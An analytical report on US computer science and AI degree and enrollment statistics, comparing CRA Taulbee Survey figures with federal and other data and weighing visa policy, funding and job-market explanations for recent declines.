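Respondents to CRA's Taulbee Survey awarded 23,180 master's degrees in computer science in 2024–25, according to *Master's Programs*. The 2025 AI Index counted 52,107 in federal records for 2023. Part of the gap comes from the 85 units that didn't respond, and most of the rest comes from colleges without computing doctorates, which CRA doesn't survey.

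Some of those colleges are very large producers. The 2026 AI Index ranks universities by AI software degrees awarded in 2024:

| Rank | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | University of Maryland Global Campus, 2,350 | Georgia Tech, 3,394 | Georgia Tech, 155 |
| 2 | Western Governors, 2,029 | UT Dallas, 2,555 | MIT, 154 |
| 3 | UC Berkeley, 1,983 | Columbia, 2,481 | Illinois, 128 |
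| 4 | Maryland, College Park, 1,877 | North Texas, 2,454 | Carnegie Mellon, 128 |
| 5 | Southern New Hampshire, 1,733 | Trine, 2,114 | Michigan, 106 |

The two institutions that awarded the most bachelor's degrees teach online. Trine University, a small private university in Indiana, awarded more software master's degrees than Illinois or Carnegie Mellon, and the Taulbee Survey probably does not cover it. Hardware degrees come from better-known engineering schools. Purdue awarded the most of these at both the bachelor's (2,083) and doctoral (329) levels.

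CSET's rankings for 2015–2021 look similar, with Western Governors and Maryland Global Campus among the ten largest producers of both bachelor's and master's degrees. The ten largest producers of doctorates included no online universities, and eight of them also ranked among the top 20 universities for computer science research. The Taulbee Survey is therefore a much better guide to doctorates than to master's degrees.

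### Counting doctorates in AI itself

Taulbee also records the research specialties of new doctorates, which IPEDS data don't show when a university files them all under computer science. Using Taulbee data, the AI Index reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent, from 362 in 2022 to 442 in 2024. The 2023 figure was 388, more than ten times the 33 doctorates recorded under the federal AI code.

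The 442 graduates in the series are only those who took jobs in industry (288), academia (145) or government (9). The index's percentages for 2024 imply a total of 459, so another 17 were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Both totals probably leave out graduates whose jobs the department didn't know. In the 2025 survey, departments couldn't give the type of employment for 28 percent of new US computing doctorates. If the same was true of AI specialists in 2024, the responding departments produced about 630 of them.

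The 22 percent rise is also uncertain. Better tracking of graduates' jobs would raise the count without any new graduates. But the number of units answering the survey fell from 182 to 157 over the same two years, which would tend to hide growth. The statement in the index's highlights that industry's share "stayed flat" is also wrong. The number going into industry barely changed (280 to 288), but the share fell from 77 to 65 percent because academic hiring nearly doubled.

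### How missing answers change the international share

CRA reports that nonresidents earned 59.9 percent of computer science master's degrees in 2025. The total includes 1,675 graduates whose residency departments didn't report, which in effect treats them as residents. Without them, the share is 64.6 percent.

Missing answers matter even more for doctoral students. CRA's *Doctoral Programs* lists 9,714 nonresidents in computer science, and their share depends on who is in the total:

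| Students in the total | Number | Nonresident share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16,989 | 57% |
| Those with known residency | 14,644 | 66% |
| Nonresidents, and residents whose race is known | 13,910 | 70% |

The 66 percent figure is the best estimate. The first total counts 2,345 students of unknown residency as non-international. The last total leaves out 734 known residents because their race is missing, which makes the international share too high.

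The same problem affects the figures for doctorates awarded. CRA says that nonresidents earned 50.4 percent and describes the rest as residents. But its table shows 962 nonresidents, 537 residents and 410 graduates of unknown residency. Among those with known residency, nonresidents earned 64 percent, much closer to the 61 percent that the Survey of Earned Doctorates found for computing in 2024.

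### Enrollment since 2024

New computer science enrollment fell at every level in CRA's cohorts in autumn 2025. Two other sources show how much of the decline in graduate programs involves international students. The first, NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), covers science, engineering and health. Quinn (2026) reports its figures for visa holders in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*. The second, the annual Open Doors report from the Institute of International Education (IIE), counts international students in all fields. Childs (2026) summarizes it in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*.

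| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computer science students, CRA cohorts | −12.9% | −10.3% | −15.0% |
| New students in all computing fields, units answering in both years | +1.2% | −15.0% | −12.8% |
| New full-time visa holders in science, engineering and health | n/a | −32.5% | −16.2% |
| All international students, any field | −0.3% | −22% | +3% |

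The bachelor's figures are the least certain. CRA's comparison of units that answered in both years shows a slight rise, even though it includes the cohort units where new computer science majors fell by about 3,000, so everything else in the comparison must have grown by about 23 percent. Computer engineering and information programs are too small to explain all of that growth, so computer science probably grew at many departments outside the cohort.

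National data suggest, though, that the number of undergraduates studying computing really has fallen. The AI Index reports that enrollment in computer science majors at four-year universities fell 11 percent from 2024 to 2025. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that computing enrollment fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent in graduate programs. The Clearinghouse will publish final figures in January.

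The largest decline in the Taulbee Survey is in total master's enrollment in computer science, which fell 26 percent, from 35,735 to 26,367. CRA thinks this "most plausibly reflects" tighter student visas, but according to its methods section, total enrollment refers to the 2024–25 academic year, and most students that year had enrolled before the visa changes of 2025. For autumn 2024, NCSES recorded a drop of only 2.7 percent in computing master's students, to 137,358. Some departments may have reported autumn 2025 enrollment by mistake, or the cohort may be unusual. Either way, 26 percent isn't a reliable estimate of the national decline.

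Open Doors totals include graduates working on Optional Practical Training (OPT), who are no longer taking classes. In 2025–26, 182,201 Indians were on OPT, more than were enrolled. The number of Indians on OPT had grown 27 percent, while Indian graduate enrollment had fallen 34 percent. The 286,168 international students counted in mathematics and computer science therefore include many people who already have their degrees.

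The decline continued in autumn 2026. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports that international graduate enrollment fell 15 percent in IIE's preliminary survey of about 800 colleges. This time the number of people on OPT also fell, by 6 percent.

### When the declines will reach degree counts

Degrees lag enrollment, so computer science bachelor's degrees in the cohorts still rose 12.8 percent in 2025, to a record 32,266, and doctorates rose 16.1 percent, to a record 1,351. Master's programs are short, so their degree count fell first, by about 3 percent, to 16,001. The rapid growth in the federal count of master's degrees may already have ended in 2024.

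| Degree | Usual time to finish | When the autumn 2025 decline should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Master's | One to two years | 2025–26 and 2026–27 |
| Bachelor's | About four years | Around 2028–29 |
| Doctorate | Five to seven years | Around 2030 to 2032 |

The bachelor's date could be earlier, because some students declare a major in their second or third year. CSET also notes that students at Western Governors University sometimes finish a bachelor's degree in six months. For doctorates, the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the median time to degree at seven years from the start of graduate school, but estimates that a rise in admissions in 2024 would show up in degree counts around 2029 or 2030. CRA expects the doctoral decline to reach degree counts in the early 2030s.

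Departments in the master's cohort that forecast their computer science degrees expect to award 10,110 next year, 4 percent fewer than the same departments forecast a year earlier. This total is not comparable with the 16,001 degrees the cohort awarded, because fewer departments answer the question about expected degrees. For bachelor's degrees, the equivalent forecast in CRA's *Bachelor's Programs* is up 4.9 percent.

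The federal master's count could fall much further than 4 percent by 2027. Students who finished two-year master's programs in spring 2024 had started in autumn 2022, when about 74,900 visa holders began full-time master's programs in science, engineering and health. By autumn 2025, that number had fallen to about 41,400. If AI-related degrees fell by the same proportion, nonresidents would earn about 48,000 master's degrees in 2026–27, down from 86,600 in 2024. If residents earned as many degrees as before, the nonresident share would drop from 63 percent to just under half. This estimate is rough because computing may not follow the trend in science, engineering and health as a whole.

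### Possible causes

Visa policy is the most likely reason for the recent fall in master's enrollment, because the number of new visa holders fell much faster than the number of new students overall. In IIE's autumn 2026 survey, 88 percent of colleges blamed the visa application process and 70 percent blamed travel restrictions. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) found that 83 percent of institutions had admitted students who faced longer visa processing. However, neither survey asked the students who did not enroll.

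The 2025 policies can't explain the whole decline. In NCSES data, the number of visa holders starting full-time master's programs had already fallen 21 percent in autumn 2024, before the Trump administration took office. New doctoral students on visas rose 2 percent that year, so the cause of the earlier drop affected mainly master's students. Cost is one possible cause, since master's students usually pay their own way, but none of these sources tests that explanation.

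Further restrictions could reduce enrollment again. The administration has proposed charging colleges at least $70,000 for each student who applies for OPT. Andrews and Shaffer, in *New Data Show Significant Declines in International Student Enrollment*, cite a survey in which 54 percent of current international students said they wouldn't have enrolled without OPT. Answers to a hypothetical question probably overstate the effect, but even half that effect would be large. Another rule would require students to get government approval to stay longer than four years, which is less time than a typical computing doctorate takes. Hollingsworth (2026) reports in *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities* that a judge has temporarily blocked this rule.

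Research funding matters more for doctoral programs, which often pay their students from grants. The number of Americans starting science doctorates also fell in 2025, according to MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026), a summary of a New York Times story. Visa rules can't explain that decline. The National Academies had found that computing departments would admit more doctoral students if they had the money and faculty to train them. CRA's cohort has since lost faculty at every tenure-track rank.

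Application data also suggest that a shortage of places limited doctoral enrollment in 2025 more than a lack of interest did. From 2022 to 2025, international applications to the cohort's computing PhD programs rose 88 percent, from 15,469 to 29,071, and domestic applications rose 44 percent. Across all respondents, departments made roughly one offer for every eight applications. Some of the increase in applications may come from people applying to more programs each. Most of the 2025 applicants had also applied before the new visa policies, since students usually apply the winter before they start. The Council of Graduate Schools reports that international applications and offers across all fields fell for autumn 2026, more for master's programs than for doctorates, so demand may be falling now even if it wasn't in 2025.

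Visas explain very little of the decline in undergraduate computing enrollment. Nonresidents make up 13 percent of computer science bachelor's students in the Taulbee Survey, and international undergraduate enrollment in all fields fell only 3 percent in autumn 2026. The AI Index attributes the decline to a weaker entry-level job market, as AI takes over some coding tasks. The Clearinghouse figures fit that explanation, though they don't show why students chose other fields. Total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly, and enrollment in health majors at four-year colleges grew 6.2 percent while computing enrollment shrank. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also cites affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans, which could be discouraging Americans from starting master's programs.

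The AI Index suggests that AI majors are gaining popularity as computer science declines. Students switching from computer science to AI could explain part of the 11 percent drop in 2025, which covers only computer science majors. They probably can't explain the 12.4 percent drop in 2026, because the Clearinghouse counts all of computer and information science, which includes the federal AI code. Students who switch to data science may leave the count, since its main codes are in a separate interdisciplinary group.
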